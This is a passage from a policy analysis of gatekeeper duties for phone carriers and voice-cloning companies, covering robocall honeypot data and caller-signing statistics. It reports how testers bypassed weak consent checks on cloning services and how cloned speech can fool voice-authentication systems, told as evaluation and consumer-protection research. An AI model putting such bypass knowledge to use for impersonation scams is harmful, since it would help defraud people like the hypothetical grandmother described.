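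Kraakman describes three roles for gatekeepers. A bouncer turns suspicious people away, a chaperone watches a client over a long relationship, and a whistleblower alerts the authorities. Under the FCC's customer rule, the originating provider acts as both bouncer and chaperone, and the May 2026 proposal would add some whistleblowing. A voice-cloning company acts as a bouncer when it checks for consent.

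Economists ask who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and call that party the cheapest cost avoider. *The Law Economics of Online Intermediary Liability* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2021) applies the idea to online platforms, and accepts liability for other people's wrongs when the intermediary could best reduce the risk at the least cost. *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2004) uses similar reasoning to argue that internet providers should bear some responsibility for computer viruses. Virus writers are almost impossible to track and usually cannot pay for the damage, while the provider controls the point where the virus enters the public network.

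The cheapest cost avoider is sometimes an individual rather than a company. Joan could defeat Ellis by taking a minute to hang up and ring Sam. But when there are ten million robocalls, one check by the originating provider takes far less effort than millions of people each learning to be suspicious. Lichtman and Posner would divide the precautions between companies and individuals in such cases, much as the law expects both drivers and pedestrians to take care.

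A gatekeeper duty must also work better than pursuing only the wrongdoer. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), which concerns corporate wrongdoing, argues that this is hard to show because so many conditions have to hold at once.

### Four conditions for success

For phone and voice-cloning companies, these theories come down to four practical conditions.

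Duties on intermediaries should work better when there are few suppliers, because an abuser needs to find only one careless company. The phone network has many companies, with more than 10,000 filings in the FCC's database, but illegal traffic seems to pass through far fewer of them, so the network meets this condition better than the total suggests.

For these duties to work, the abuser should have no easy substitute for the intermediary's service. Kraakman (1998) wrote in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* that success against deliberate wrongdoing depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can get around honest gatekeepers. Zittrain gives the example of Grokster, a file-sharing company that lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005. The ruling had no practical effect on the use of such software, because newer versions often had no central company to shut down. Ellis could similarly avoid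 voice-cloning companies by using an open-weight model, but he has fewer ways around the phone companies.

For the duty to work, the supplier must be able to see the misuse. The Laboratorium (2023), a law and technology blog, outlines an economic model in which a platform knows only the probability that a piece of content is harmful. The platform can remove the content, leave it up or pay to investigate. An originating provider has much the same choice. It can spot a bulk campaign in its own records at almost no cost, but investigating a single call like Ellis's would cost far more than the provider earns from the call.

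Finally, the penalty has to exceed the revenue from abusive customers, and it must not fall hardest on companies that look for abuse. Kraakman describes an argument by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen that a firm liable for every wrong by its staff may avoid monitoring them, since anything it discovers can become evidence against it. A duty to take reasonable monitoring steps removes that incentive, and a KYC duty does the same for customer checks.

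### A simple model of what a control removes

The first three conditions fit into a short formula. It is only illustrative, and the numbers below are invented. Let *c* be the share of supply that a control covers, *s* the share of abusers it stops there, and *d* the share of those stopped who move elsewhere and carry on. Then:

reduction = *c* × *s* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose a rule covers providers serving 90% of abusive callers, checks stop half of the abusers at those providers, and 60% of the people stopped find another route. Out of 100 abusers, 90 face a check and 45 fail it. Of those 45, 27 get through somewhere else and 18 give up, so the rule reduces the number of abusive callers by 18%.

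Extending the rule to every provider would raise the reduction only to 20%. Cutting displacement from 60% to 30% instead would raise the reduction to 31.5%. In this example, regulators would gain more by closing the other routes than by covering the last tenth of the market.

The three shares also affect one another. An abuser turned away by one provider can apply to the next, and if each check independently stops half of all attempts, seven out of eight abusers will get an account within three applications. Wider coverage does not solve this, because all three providers already run the check. Telling one another whom they have refused would help.

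The formula counts abusers, not losses. The abusers who give up are probably those who were making the least money, so an 18% fall in their number could mean a smaller fall in victims' losses.

### Fines, shell companies and disconnection

Suppose that a provider earns one cent from each illegal call and the FCC adopts its proposed fine of $2,500 per call. The provider would lose money on these calls if the FCC detected and fined more than one in 250,000 of them, because the average fine per call would then exceed one cent. So in theory, even weak enforcement should be enough to deter the provider.

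But the calculation works only if the FCC can collect its fines. If it recovers 1% of what it imposes, the chance of detection has to be a hundred times higher, or one call in 2,500. Even certain detection may not deter the owners of a short-lived shell company. For example, a shell might carry 10 million illegal calls and earn $100,000, of which its owners withdraw all but $5,000. The fine could start at $25 billion, but the FCC could take at most $5,000. The owners would keep the other $95,000 however large the fine was.

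Kraakman explains that employers often have to pay for their employees' wrongs because people who cannot pay damages have too little reason to take care. A shell company acting as gatekeeper creates the same problem because it cannot pay either. The law can instead hold liable someone who can pay, such as the shell's owners or the larger phone company that accepted its calls. It can also require money in advance, as the FCC would with a letter of credit.

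Disconnection cuts off future revenue, which the owners cannot withdraw beforehand, and nobody has to find them or sue to collect a debt.

Disconnecting a shell company works better when regulators act quickly and when returning under a new name is expensive. A shell that costs $5,000 to set up and earns $1,000 a day has to survive for more than five days to make a profit. If regulators disconnect it after three days, its owners lose $2,000. If they take 90 days, the owners make $85,000. But if a replacement costs only $500, the owners make $2,500 on each one even if it lasts only three days. Checks on new companies make disconnection more effective by raising the cost of returning.

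### Evidence from spam sellers and their banks

The best-known test of this theory comes from email spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the stage of the business at which spam sellers had the fewest alternatives. They collected about 969 million web links from spam between August and October 2010 and visited sites on the domains behind 98% of them. They grouped the sites selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software into 45 sales programs, then tried to make 120 purchases to find out who handled the money. Card issuers authorized 76 of the purchases, and the records led to 13 banks acting for the sellers. Three of those banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

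Other stages looked concentrated too. One Russian company, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. But a seller could buy a new domain for under a dollar from any of roughly 900 accredited registrars, whereas opening a new bank account took days or weeks of checks, and few banks would knowingly accept such customers. The researchers kept buying for four more months. Many programs changed banks in that time, but only one bank was added to the list. Banks were therefore a promising chokepoint, a stage that abusers must pass through and where a few companies can stop them. The study did not test what would happen if the banks acted.

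Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing the banks would not end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and much spam did not sell goods directly.

A test came soon afterward, when brand owners began reporting sellers' accounts to the card networks, which could fine the banks. Over two years, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (*Priceless*, 2012) followed 40 programs that sold medicines or software. They placed 676 orders through 30 banks, and 429 succeeded. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints, which let them compare what happened after a seller's account went out of use with and without a complaint.

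| Next purchase from the same program | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly pushed sellers to new banks. The share that stopped selling was only slightly higher than among accounts with no complaint, and it is based on ten accounts. The table probably understates the effect of complaints, because it includes only accounts that had already gone out of use and so misses any effect complaints had in closing them. Brand owners also chose which accounts to target, so accounts with and without complaints may have differed from the start.

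The result for software was stronger. Sales ended after 6 of the 16 accounts that drew complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 that did not. One software company had pursued every program and then each new account it opened. Sellers on Russian-language forums wrote that the trade was finished. Complaints about medicines were less thorough, and sales ended after 4 of the 32 accounts that drew them, a lower rate than among accounts without complaints. McCoy and colleagues concluded that closing accounts "here and there" raises sellers' costs, but that only relentless follow-up persuades them to quit.

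Banks that took on risky merchants commonly held back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days, so a seller forced to leave could forfeit more than $1 million even if it found a new bank. Unlike a fine, a holdback works against a shell company because the bank already has the money. Phone companies do not ordinarily hold such a sum, which is one reason to expect weaker results from telephone rules. Another is that there are many more phone companies willing to take a doubtful customer than there were banks willing to take a spam seller.

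The sellers who survived adapted. Some disguised their payments. In 2010 nearly 90% of the medicine purchases carried the correct business code, but in the last two months of the study close to 70% carried a false one, such as the code for a grocery store. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency. Others stopped selling the complaining company's products, which left that company with no grounds to object.

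### Honest customers and borrowed identities

Critics argue that customer checks burden honest people, who give their real details, while abusers buy stolen identities or pay someone to open an account for them. The burden can be large because honest customers far outnumber abusers. If 10 of 1,000 applicants are abusers, and a check rejects half of the abusers and 2% of everyone else, it turns away 5 abusers and about 20 honest customers.

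Heavy penalties can make this worse. Hamdani argued in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (2002) that full liability would lead internet providers to censor too much, because their interests differ from their users'. If a mistake could cost $2,500 per call, a phone company has a similar reason to refuse small customers it has doubts about, since it expects to earn a few dollars a month from each.

Lichtman and Posner reply that many businesses benefit people other than their customers, and that nobody would excuse restaurants from the health code because they bring customers to neighboring businesses. If liability drives away users whom society wants online, Lichtman and Posner would keep the liability and subsidize access. A subsidy addresses higher prices better than wrongful refusals, because a start-up that a provider has mistaken for a fraud needs a quick way to appeal more than it needs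 a subsidy.

Identity checks also deter customers a company wants. Some of the medicine sellers in McCoy and colleagues' study began asking buyers for photo identification to keep out investigators making test purchases. One marketer for such a seller complained that only about 10% of his orders now went through. Ordinary phone customers would probably react less strongly, because people buying from an illegal pharmacy have unusual reasons for caution.

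Identity checks can still deter some abusers who use stolen or hired identities, because those identities cost money. Google (2015) reported that its action against bulk registration had made fake Google accounts 30–40% more expensive on the black market. The accounts were still for sale, and whether a higher price deters a buyer depends on how much the buyer earns from each account. If a borrowed identity costs $100 and lasts for 1,000 calls, it adds ten cents per call. A robocall campaign that makes two cents a call would then lose money, but the extra ten cents would hardly matter to Ellis, who hopes to get several thousand dollars from Joan.

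## Tests of consent and identity checks

Ellis needs a copy of Sam's voice before he needs a phone line. A consent check helps Sam only if it stops some of the customers who lack permission. The share it stops is *s* in the formula above. Several groups have tested these checks by signing up as ordinary customers and trying to copy a voice.

### Four kinds of consent check

Voice-cloning companies use four main kinds of check, given here from weakest to strongest.

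In one test of consent, the customer ticks a box to declare that they have the right to copy the voice. This does not stop anyone who is willing to lie, but it gives the company grounds to close the account later.

Some companies require the customer to supply a recording of the speaker agreeing to have their voice copied, usually in set words. The company should then confirm that the recording contains those words and that the voice matches the sample to be cloned, because without both checks the recording is little better evidence of consent than a ticked box.

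A voice-cloning service can test consent by showing a new text and recording someone reading it on the spot. Software then compares the words with the text and the voice with the uploaded sample. Because nobody can predict the text, the person whose voice is in the sample would ordinarily have to be there to read it.

**Access by approval only.** The company decides who may use the tool and can ask what each customer wants it for. Claburn reported in The Register in March 2025 that Microsoft had not released its VALL-E 2 voice model to the public because of the risk of impersonation, and that OpenAI had limited access to its Voice Engine. Requiring approval is the closest of the four to a KYC duty. But it checks the customer and not the speaker, so Ellis could still get access by applying as an audiobook producer, unless the company also asked for proof of Sam's agreement.

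The stronger checks also shut out some honest customers. A person who has lost the ability to speak may want a clone made from old recordings but cannot read a new phrase aloud. A company that relies on this test needs another way to verify such customers, probably by having a staff member review each case.

All of these except the recorded statement appear either in Le Fil IA's *Meilleures API de clonage vocal en 2026* (September 2026), which compares seven providers, or among the practices that Claburn described. According to Le Fil IA, Cartesia and Inworld ask only for a declaration of rights, ElevenLabs runs a live check for its "professional" clones, and Fish Audio verifies ownership of the voice in real time. AI agents wrote the comparison from another outlet's article and no human reviewed it before publication, so it is weak evidence on the details. It lists prices from $12.50 to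 $100 per million characters of text. At those prices, a 600-character plea for bail money would cost Ellis at most six cents, which will not deter him.

### How voice matching goes wrong

Matching software turns each recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice. Call the list for the uploaded sample *x* and the list for the live phrase *y*. A common measure of how alike they are is

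similarity = (*x* · *y*) / (|*x*| |*y*|)

which comes close to 1 when the two voices are nearly the same. The company picks a threshold *t* and accepts the request if the similarity is at least *t*.

The software makes a false acceptance when it passes someone who is not the speaker, and a false refusal when it rejects the real speaker, perhaps because of a cold or a bad microphone. Raising the threshold *t* makes false acceptances less common but false refusals more common.

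Take a million requests, of which 990,000 come from the real speakers and 10,000 from people without permission. The rates below are invented.

| Setting | False acceptance rate | False refusal rate | Clones made without permission | Real speakers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient threshold | 1% | 3% | 100 | 29,700 |
| Strict threshold | 0.1% | 10% | 10 | 99,000 |
| Lenient threshold, impostors use cloned speech | 40% | 3% | 4,000 | 29,700 |

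At the lenient threshold, the software refuses 39,600 requests, three-quarters of them from honest people. The strict threshold prevents another 90 bad clones but wrongly refuses 69,300 more requests. A company that earns money from each customer will be tempted to choose the lenient threshold.

Companies can refuse fewer real speakers by allowing retries. If each attempt were independent, allowing three would cut the number of real speakers refused from 29,700 to about 27 and raise the number of ordinary impostors accepted only from 100 to about 297. The gain would be smaller in practice, because a speaker refused because of a cold would probably fail again on the next attempt. Retries are much more dangerous when impostors use cloned speech. If each attempt had a 40% chance of success, about 7,840 of the 10,000 impostors would get through within three attempts.

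The last row of the table matters most because a good clone is designed to match the original closely on any measure of similarity. A company therefore needs a second program that tries to tell synthetic speech from live speech.

Researchers have measured the equal error rates of such detectors in ASVspoof, a recurring public contest. This is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misclassifies real and synthetic speech equally often. In the 2021 contest, the best entry scored about 1.3% on speech sent over telephone and internet-calling links. The best result was about 16% on a separate set of compressed recordings, which included speech from sources the entrants had not trained on. Detectors tend to do worse on synthetic voices unlike those they were trained on, and new voice models come out frequently.

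Kassis and Hengartner (2023), in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, attacked the kind of system that banks use to recognize callers, which combines voice matching with a detector for fake speech. Their attacks succeeded up to 99% of the time within six attempts against the weaker systems. These systems protect accounts rather than cloning tools, and both attacks and defenses have changed since the study. Voice-cloning companies do not seem to publish comparable error rates for their own consent checks.

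### The Consumer Reports test

Early tests mostly involved imitations of politicians. For *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried popular cloning tools 240 times, and 80% of the attempts produced a convincing false statement in a political leader's voice. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Speechify and PlayHT had the fewest safeguards of the tools in that test. Speechify had a policy against cloning without consent but no visible means of enforcing it, and PlayHT had no such policy.

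In March 2025, Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests products, published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which examined whether ordinary people were protected. Its technology policy director described the method to a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025). Staff chose six free or cheap products with different safeguards against misuse, then tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio.

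| Product | Consent step | Details needed to sign up | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | Ticked box or similar declaration | Name, email address or both | Free |
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box or similar declaration | More than a name and email address | $5 |
| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Name, email address or both | Free |
| Resemble AI | Live recording | More than a name and email address | $1 |

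Consumer Reports staff easily cloned a voice with the four products that relied on a declaration. They also got past Resemble AI's live recording step, but IT Brew reported that they did not find the resulting voice "compelling." They found a way around Descript's consent statement as well. NBC Miami, which carried NBC News' account, called Descript's safeguard "somewhat effective" and said the other five were easy to bypass. Consumer Reports counted only four failures because it gave Resemble AI credit for having a technical check at all.

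A company with a strong consent check did not necessarily have a strong identity check. Descript had the best consent check of the six and one of the weakest sign-up checks. ElevenLabs required only a declaration of consent but took a payment, which can leave a trail. If Ellis had defeated Descript's check, the police might have found only an invented email address. Consumer Reports recommended that companies both confirm the speaker's consent with a unique script and collect payment card details as a basic KYC step. Requiring a card is only a modest obstacle, since fraudsters can buy stolen ones.

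The staff picked products that differed in their safeguards, so the result of four out of six does not estimate how common weak checks are across the industry. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* lists further limitations: the sample was small, the study relied on what companies said about themselves, and some companies did not answer. But one successful test is enough to show that a stranger could copy a voice with only a declaration.

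A test of a consent or identity check cannot by itself show how much fraud the check prevents, because fraudsters it stops may clone the voice elsewhere. To measure the fraud prevented, researchers would need to know how many fraudsters tried to clone a voice, how many the company stopped, and where those it stopped went next.

In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED to ask how many users had tried to clone a voice without consent, and how many of them the company had caught before it generated the clone and how many only afterward (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She also asked ElevenLabs what percentage of attempts to copy blocked public figures it stopped, and how it kept banned users from coming back. According to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026), ElevenLabs replied that it had "a comprehensive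 set of safeguards," including automated and human reviews, and the other three companies did not immediately respond.

Counts of this kind would be hard to interpret, since a company that caught 10,000 attempts might have an excellent detector or a great many criminal customers. The split between early and late detection would be more useful, because a clone found after a week may already have been used to make calls.

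### What the companies have changed

Some companies defended their practices when Consumer Reports questioned them in November 2024. Resemble AI told NBC News that it had "robust safeguards" against impersonation. ElevenLabs listed customer screening, a live check called Voice CAPTCHA and a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. Yet ElevenLabs had asked the testers only for a declaration. The live check probably applied to professional clones but not to the quicker "instant" ones. Le Fil IA still described the service that way in September 2026. If so, Ellis could avoid the live check by choosing an instant clone.

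ElevenLabs has since added measures that work at other stages. In *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026), last updated in October, it says that it can automatically block some scam scripts before generating the audio, and that it can trace audio back to the account that made it. In June 2026 it adopted SynthID, Google's inaudible watermark (Sood, 2026, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID*). The elections statement also describes Voice CAPTCHA, but it does not specify which clones require it and gives no figures for attempts or blocks.

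Of these measures, only a scam filter could stop Ellis after he has a copy of Sam's voice, because it checks the text he types. It can make the same two kinds of error as voice matching, since "I've been in an accident and I need money" could come from a fraudster's script or a radio play.

Speechify seems to have added a step as well. In the Consumer Reports test it asked only for a declaration, but by 2026 it also showed customers a script to read aloud. The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, says the new step checks nothing.

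### The complaint against Speechify

Students at UCLA's law school helped the Consumer Federation of America prepare a complaint, which it filed in July 2026 with the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. The text, *Draft Complaint* (2026), describes tests of Speechify's free and paid services. The testers opened accounts with only an email address and cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure. They report that the service accepted speech that did not match the on-screen script. Speechify's software did not compare the two, so the recorded statement was no stronger evidence of consent than the box that customers ticked next.

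The testers then typed in scripts from known scams, including a false tax demand, a boss who wanted gift cards, and a grandchild who needed $5,000 for bail after a car crash. The last is almost exactly what Ellis plans to say to Joan. According to the complaint, the service read every script without a warning. The testers also made it repeat the message of the 2024 New Hampshire robocall in an imitation of President Biden's voice.

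Speechify's cheapest plan that included cloning cost $19 a month, and according to the complaint the company charged for a full year, or $228, at once. That might put off a prankster but not someone who hopes to take thousands of dollars from each victim. The testers also found that the limits on free accounts were easy to get around.

The federation makes two main arguments under the Federal Trade Commission Act. It first argues that the practices are unfair, meaning that they cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Sam's case fits this test well, because he may never have heard of Speechify and so could not have protected himself by choosing a better service. The federation also argues that a consent step that checks nothing deceives customers, because they will assume that it protects people.

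The deception argument is the weaker of the two. It rests on Speechify's customers being misled, but the people who lose most are Sam and Joan, who never see the consent screen. The argument could also give a company a reason to remove a useless script instead of making it work, although the federation argues that the ticked box is deceptive too. The unfairness argument depends more on whether a better check was affordable. The complaint mentions live confirmation by the speaker and consent from the speaker's own account, and several of Speechify's competitors already offer some form of live check.

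These are one advocacy group's allegations, and Speechify does not appear to have answered them in public. According to the complaint, the company had not answered Consumer Reports' questions either. The federation cites large national losses to impersonation scams but does not show how many of those scams involved Speechify, or any cloned voice. Its tests show that a fraudster could have used the service for Ellis's script, but they do not measure how often anyone has done so.

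### Testing identity checks on a large scale

Consumer Reports tried six voice-cloning products, each with one employee's voice. *Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2012) reports the best-known test of identity checks, which covered thousands of firms in a different business, setting up companies for clients. Like an anonymous phone account, a shell company with no known owner is useful to criminals because it hides who they are. International standards call on these firms to find out who their clients are.

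The researchers posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 agents in 182 countries. Each email asked for help setting up a company confidentially. They varied the wording at random to compare how agents treated different kinds of customer. In some emails, the customer's background suggested corruption or terrorist financing. Others mentioned the international rules, or offered extra money to avoid them.

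Of the agents who replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Agents in tax havens followed the rules more often than agents in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Many agents paid little attention to obvious signs of risk. Reminding agents of the rules did not make them ask for documents more often, but offering extra money made them ask much less often.

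With 22% of responding agents asking for nothing, a customer does not have to search for long. If each reply were independent, the chance of finding at least one such agent would be

1 − 0.78ⁿ

after *n* replies, or about 71% after five and 92% after ten. A regulator could raise the share of careful agents from 78% to 90%, and a criminal who was prepared to collect ten replies would still have a 65% chance of success.

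Randomizing the wording makes this study stronger than a simple count of failures, because it also tests what changes an agent's behavior. The result on reminders weakens the idea that phone companies mainly need clearer guidance. If agents who knew the rules still did not ask, a company that prefers not to know its customers will probably ignore a better manual too. The result on extra payment supports the view that money drives these decisions.

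The comparison with telephone providers is limited because a client pays an agent a fee once, while a telephone provider can monitor its customers' traffic for as long as they stay. The experiment mainly recorded whether agents asked for documents, and an agent who asked might still have accepted a forgery. Agents who ignored the emails might have been suspicious or busy, so the percentages among those who replied probably make the industry look somewhat worse than it is. The emails are more than a decade old, and many countries have changed their company laws since.

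No well-known experiment on this scale has tested telephony APIs or services that sell AI calling agents. One would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could open accounts with a few hundred providers, randomly vary whether the applicant gave a home address, a virtual office or a foreign internet address, and record what each provider asked for and how many calls it would allow on the first day. The accounts could call the researchers' own numbers, so the experiment would need no victims. The results would help test the FCC's belief that many originating providers already check their customers, which is part of the basis for its low estimate of the cost.

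### Models that anyone can download

None of these tests covers open-weight voice models, which Ellis could run without opening an account. Developers released many of them in 2025 and 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, called the pace "incredible" in its *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks models for speech and voice cloning. An anonymous hobbyist's site, tts-bench, compares 99 open-source speech models on three home computers and scores how closely they copy a voice. Senator Hassan's letters cite a September 2025 study by the security firm NCC Group, which found that people with limited skill and money could get the tools to change their voice into someone else's during a live conversation. With such tools, Ellis could answer Joan's questions in Sam's voice instead of playing her a recording.

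Some companies that run checks on their hosted services also release free models. Resemble AI, which had one of the two technical consent checks in the Consumer Reports test, released a free model called Chatterbox in May 2025. Fish Audio raised $52 million while giving its voice models away and charging businesses for speed and reliability (Dina, 2026, *Fish Audio raises $52m to give voice AI away & charge enterprises*). Its hosted service verifies ownership of a voice, but the company cannot make people run that check when they use the models on their own computers.

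Companies that release free models do not seem to have inferior technology. In September 2026 Hume, which also sells voice cloning, published a ranking in which three people rated how closely 11 models reproduced 25 voices. According to Le Fil IA, a Fish Audio model came first with 4.03 out of 5, and ElevenLabs' newest model came last with 2.91.

A model is hard to withdraw once it has been released, as Microsoft's experience with VibeVoice illustrates. The company had kept VALL-E 2 private, but it published VibeVoice in August 2025. It disabled the project's code page in early September, after finding that people had used the model in ways it did not intend. By then others had made copies, which the license allowed them to share.

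Callum Hood, head of research at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Michigan Public that weak safeguards at some companies make all of them more vulnerable. Even if every company had perfect checks, fraudsters could avoid them by using downloadable models. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, acknowledged in her interview with Claburn that open-source software complicates matters, but thought it was still worthwhile to press American companies to do better.

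Her position is reasonable if many fraudsters choose a website because it is quick and would not bother to set up a model themselves. Nobody appears to have measured how many fit that description. Their share is likely to shrink as the software gets easier to install, and one skilled person can already run a free model and sell recordings to other fraudsters. Consent checks are cheap enough to justify requiring hosted services to have one that works, but they are more likely to stop a casual impersonator than an organized group that makes its living from calls like the one to Joan.

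## Phone traffic measurements and caller authentication

Consumer Reports could show that a consent check fails, but not how many fraudsters a working check had stopped. Unwanted phone calls are easier to count, and researchers have recorded them since before the FCC's June 2021 deadline for large phone companies to adopt STIR/SHAKEN. Researchers can therefore study whether the calls became rarer and how callers responded.

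### What each kind of data can see

A honeypot is a set of unused phone numbers that nobody has a reason to call, so nearly every call it receives is unsolicited, apart from misdials and calls meant for a number's previous owner. Researchers can record these calls and keep the full call request, including any signature. But a fraudster who chooses a victim because she is a particular person's grandmother would never call a honeypot. Honeypots therefore measure mass calling and provide little evidence about targeted fraud. They also record no losses, because the numbers have no real users to defraud. Callers may also drop numbers that never lead to a sale, which would lower the honeypot's count even if they called everyone else as often as before.

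Phone companies and the analytics firms they hire see calls to real subscribers. The analytics company Transaction Network Services (TNS, 2026) draws on more than 1.9 billion call events a day from over 150 phone companies. Ellis's call to Joan could be among them, but the software would have to infer whether it was fraudulent from the number, the timing and other subscribers' complaints. Prasad and colleagues object that such firms keep their methods secret, so outsiders cannot check their accuracy. A firm's published robocall rate can also change because the firm changed its software, even if the calls stayed the same.

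TNS and TransNexus publish the most frequent figures on signed calls. Both sell tools for dealing with robocalls, so they benefit from the finding that signatures alone are not enough.

### Five years of unwanted calls

The Robocall Observatory, the main honeypot in the study by Prasad and colleagues, is a set of internet phone numbers connected to an automatic answering system. The system answers some of the calls, says "Hello" and records for up to 60 seconds. Between April 1, 2019 and May 25, 2024, the observatory received 10,056,650 calls, or about 5,349 a day. It recorded 2.3 million of them, but only about a quarter of the recordings contained enough speech to analyze.

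The researchers also used RRAPTOR, a commercial honeypot that plays recorded prompts to keep callers talking. It answered all 948,775 calls it received between January and late May 2024. The prompts matter because some callers now check whether anyone is listening. In one campaign, a voice on a call to the Observatory asked for the owner of the business and hung up after six seconds of silence. When the same campaign called RRAPTOR, the prompts kept the call going through several exchanges.

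Sound filled more than a tenth of the call in 67% of RRAPTOR's calls and 42% of the Observatory's. In 2024, RRAPTOR collected 2,325 callback numbers, while the Observatory collected 247. Prasad and colleagues credit the prompts for this difference, but RRAPTOR also received nearly three times as many calls over those months and answered every one, so the prompts probably explain only part of it.

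The researchers grouped calls into campaigns, meaning sets of calls that play the same audio. They turned each recording into a list of 768 numbers, much as voice-matching software does, and grouped recordings whose lists were close together. This sorted 360,723 of the Observatory's calls into 43,822 campaigns. If a caller used AI to reword every message, the software could split one operation into many campaigns or discard its calls as unrelated. The grouping will therefore become less reliable as synthetic speech gets cheaper, but the count of calls does not depend on it.

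Prasad and colleagues conclude that robocalls fell by between 25% and 50% over the five years. The totals they report support a fall near the top of that range. The Observatory received about 7,200 calls a day before November 2021 and about 3,450 a day afterward, a drop of 52%.

The fall was uneven. A straight line fitted to the monthly counts accounts for only 23% of their variation (R² = 0.227). The line's reported slope, 127 fewer calls per month, is also hard to reconcile with the headline result. At that rate, the monthly count would fall by about 8,000 over the whole period, only 5% of the average month.

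The researchers do not attribute the decline to any single cause. Call signing spread in the same years as call-blocking software, faster tracing and new enforcement. All of these affected the whole country, so the honeypot had no unaffected phones for comparison. According to the study, the new enforcement ended nearly all the campaigns it targeted.

The decline may also have ended. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, estimates that robocalls averaged 2.56 billion a month in 2025, the highest since 2019. This estimate covers calls to ordinary people, while the honeypot data covers calls to unused numbers, so the two could differ even for the same year.

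### A honeypot in 65 countries

Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026) cite the PIRG figure in *Robocalls*, the first honeypot study to cover every inhabited continent. They work for Infobip, which sells telephony and messaging APIs. Their honeypot of more than 100,000 numbers produced 8.7 million call records over nine months, and they report findings on 65 countries.

The study found robocalls in many countries, but the United States was by far the largest target. The researchers also published 677 recordings and 839 transcripts in English, Spanish, Chinese and Polish, sorted into 28 campaigns. A person checked each recording and transcript. There is only about one transcript for every 10,000 call records, so the study is stronger evidence on where and when robocallers call than on what they say.

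The United States has one of the oldest signing mandates and the worst robocall problem, but it adopted the mandate because it already had so many robocalls. It is also a rich country where one language reaches most people, so it would probably attract more of these calls than most countries under any rules. A comparison of countries at a single point in time cannot separate these explanations from a failure of STIR/SHAKEN.

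Altwlkany and colleagues nonetheless write that the signing systems "have, frankly, not been effective." They base this on earlier papers, including the one by Prasad and colleagues, not on a test with their own honeypot.

### How callers adapted to signing

The Observatory began recording signatures in November 2021, when about 60% of its calls carried one. By May 2024, about 80% did. The two honeypots recorded similar shares in 2024, although they belong to different operators and answer calls differently.

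| Signature on unsolicited calls, January to May 2024 | Robocall Observatory | RRAPTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Level A | 51% | 44% |
| Level B | 14% | 13% |
| Level C | 14% | 25% |
| None | 21% | 18% |

Signed calls rose partly because more phone companies began signing all their customers' calls. More of a robocaller's calls would have been signed even if the robocaller had changed nothing.

The large share at level A is harder to explain that way. A provider that signs a call at level A vouches for both the customer and the number, so robocallers whose calls are signed at that level must have rented real numbers from a provider that accepted them, or found one that signs falsely. If the system had shut such callers out, most of the remaining robocalls would be unsigned or at level C. Prasad and colleagues therefore conclude that robocallers have adapted. They describe a growing trend of bulk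 robocalls from legitimate numbers, with the originating providers authenticating the calls.

Callers also change numbers so often that a verified number reveals little about them. RRAPTOR's 948,775 calls came from 544,129 different valid numbers, an average of fewer than two calls per number. Prasad and colleagues estimated that a phone company blocking every number reported to the Federal Trade Commission could have stopped at most 21% of the calls to the Observatory and 12% of those to RRAPTOR. These figures are too high because they assume that each complaint arrived before the call, and complaints often came later.

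If Ellis rented his number on the morning of the call, Joan's mobile company would have no record of how he had used it, even if the call carried a valid signature.

### How many signatures survive

TransNexus measures the share of calls that still carry a signature when they reach the phone companies that use its software. The share fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, even as more companies gained permission to sign. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from January 2026* (2026) puts it at 44.9%, and *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026) puts it at 54.3%, a record at the time and 5.5 points higher than in June. A jump that large in one month could come from wider progress, but it could also come from a few big companies changing how they route calls or from a change in TransNexus' customers.

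TNS (2026) found signatures on 85% of the traffic between the seven largest carriers in 2025, but on only 17.5% of the traffic between smaller ones. The share for the largest carriers was already 85% in 2023 (TNS, 2024). The share for smaller carriers had risen to about 20% by mid-2026.

Older, non-internet links cause much of this loss because they cannot carry the token. A small number of them can do a lot of damage when a call passes through several companies. Let *p* be the share of calls that the originating provider signs, *q* the chance that the token survives each handover, and *n* the number of handovers. Then:

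share arriving signed = *p* × *q*ⁿ

Suppose, using invented figures, that providers sign 95% of calls and the token survives 90% of handovers. A call that goes straight from one company to another would arrive signed 86% of the time, and a call with four handovers 62% of the time. If the token survived 80% of handovers, the share after four would fall to 39%. Small companies usually depend on others to carry their calls, so a smaller share of their calls would arrive signed than of the largest carriers' calls, even if both signed the same share.

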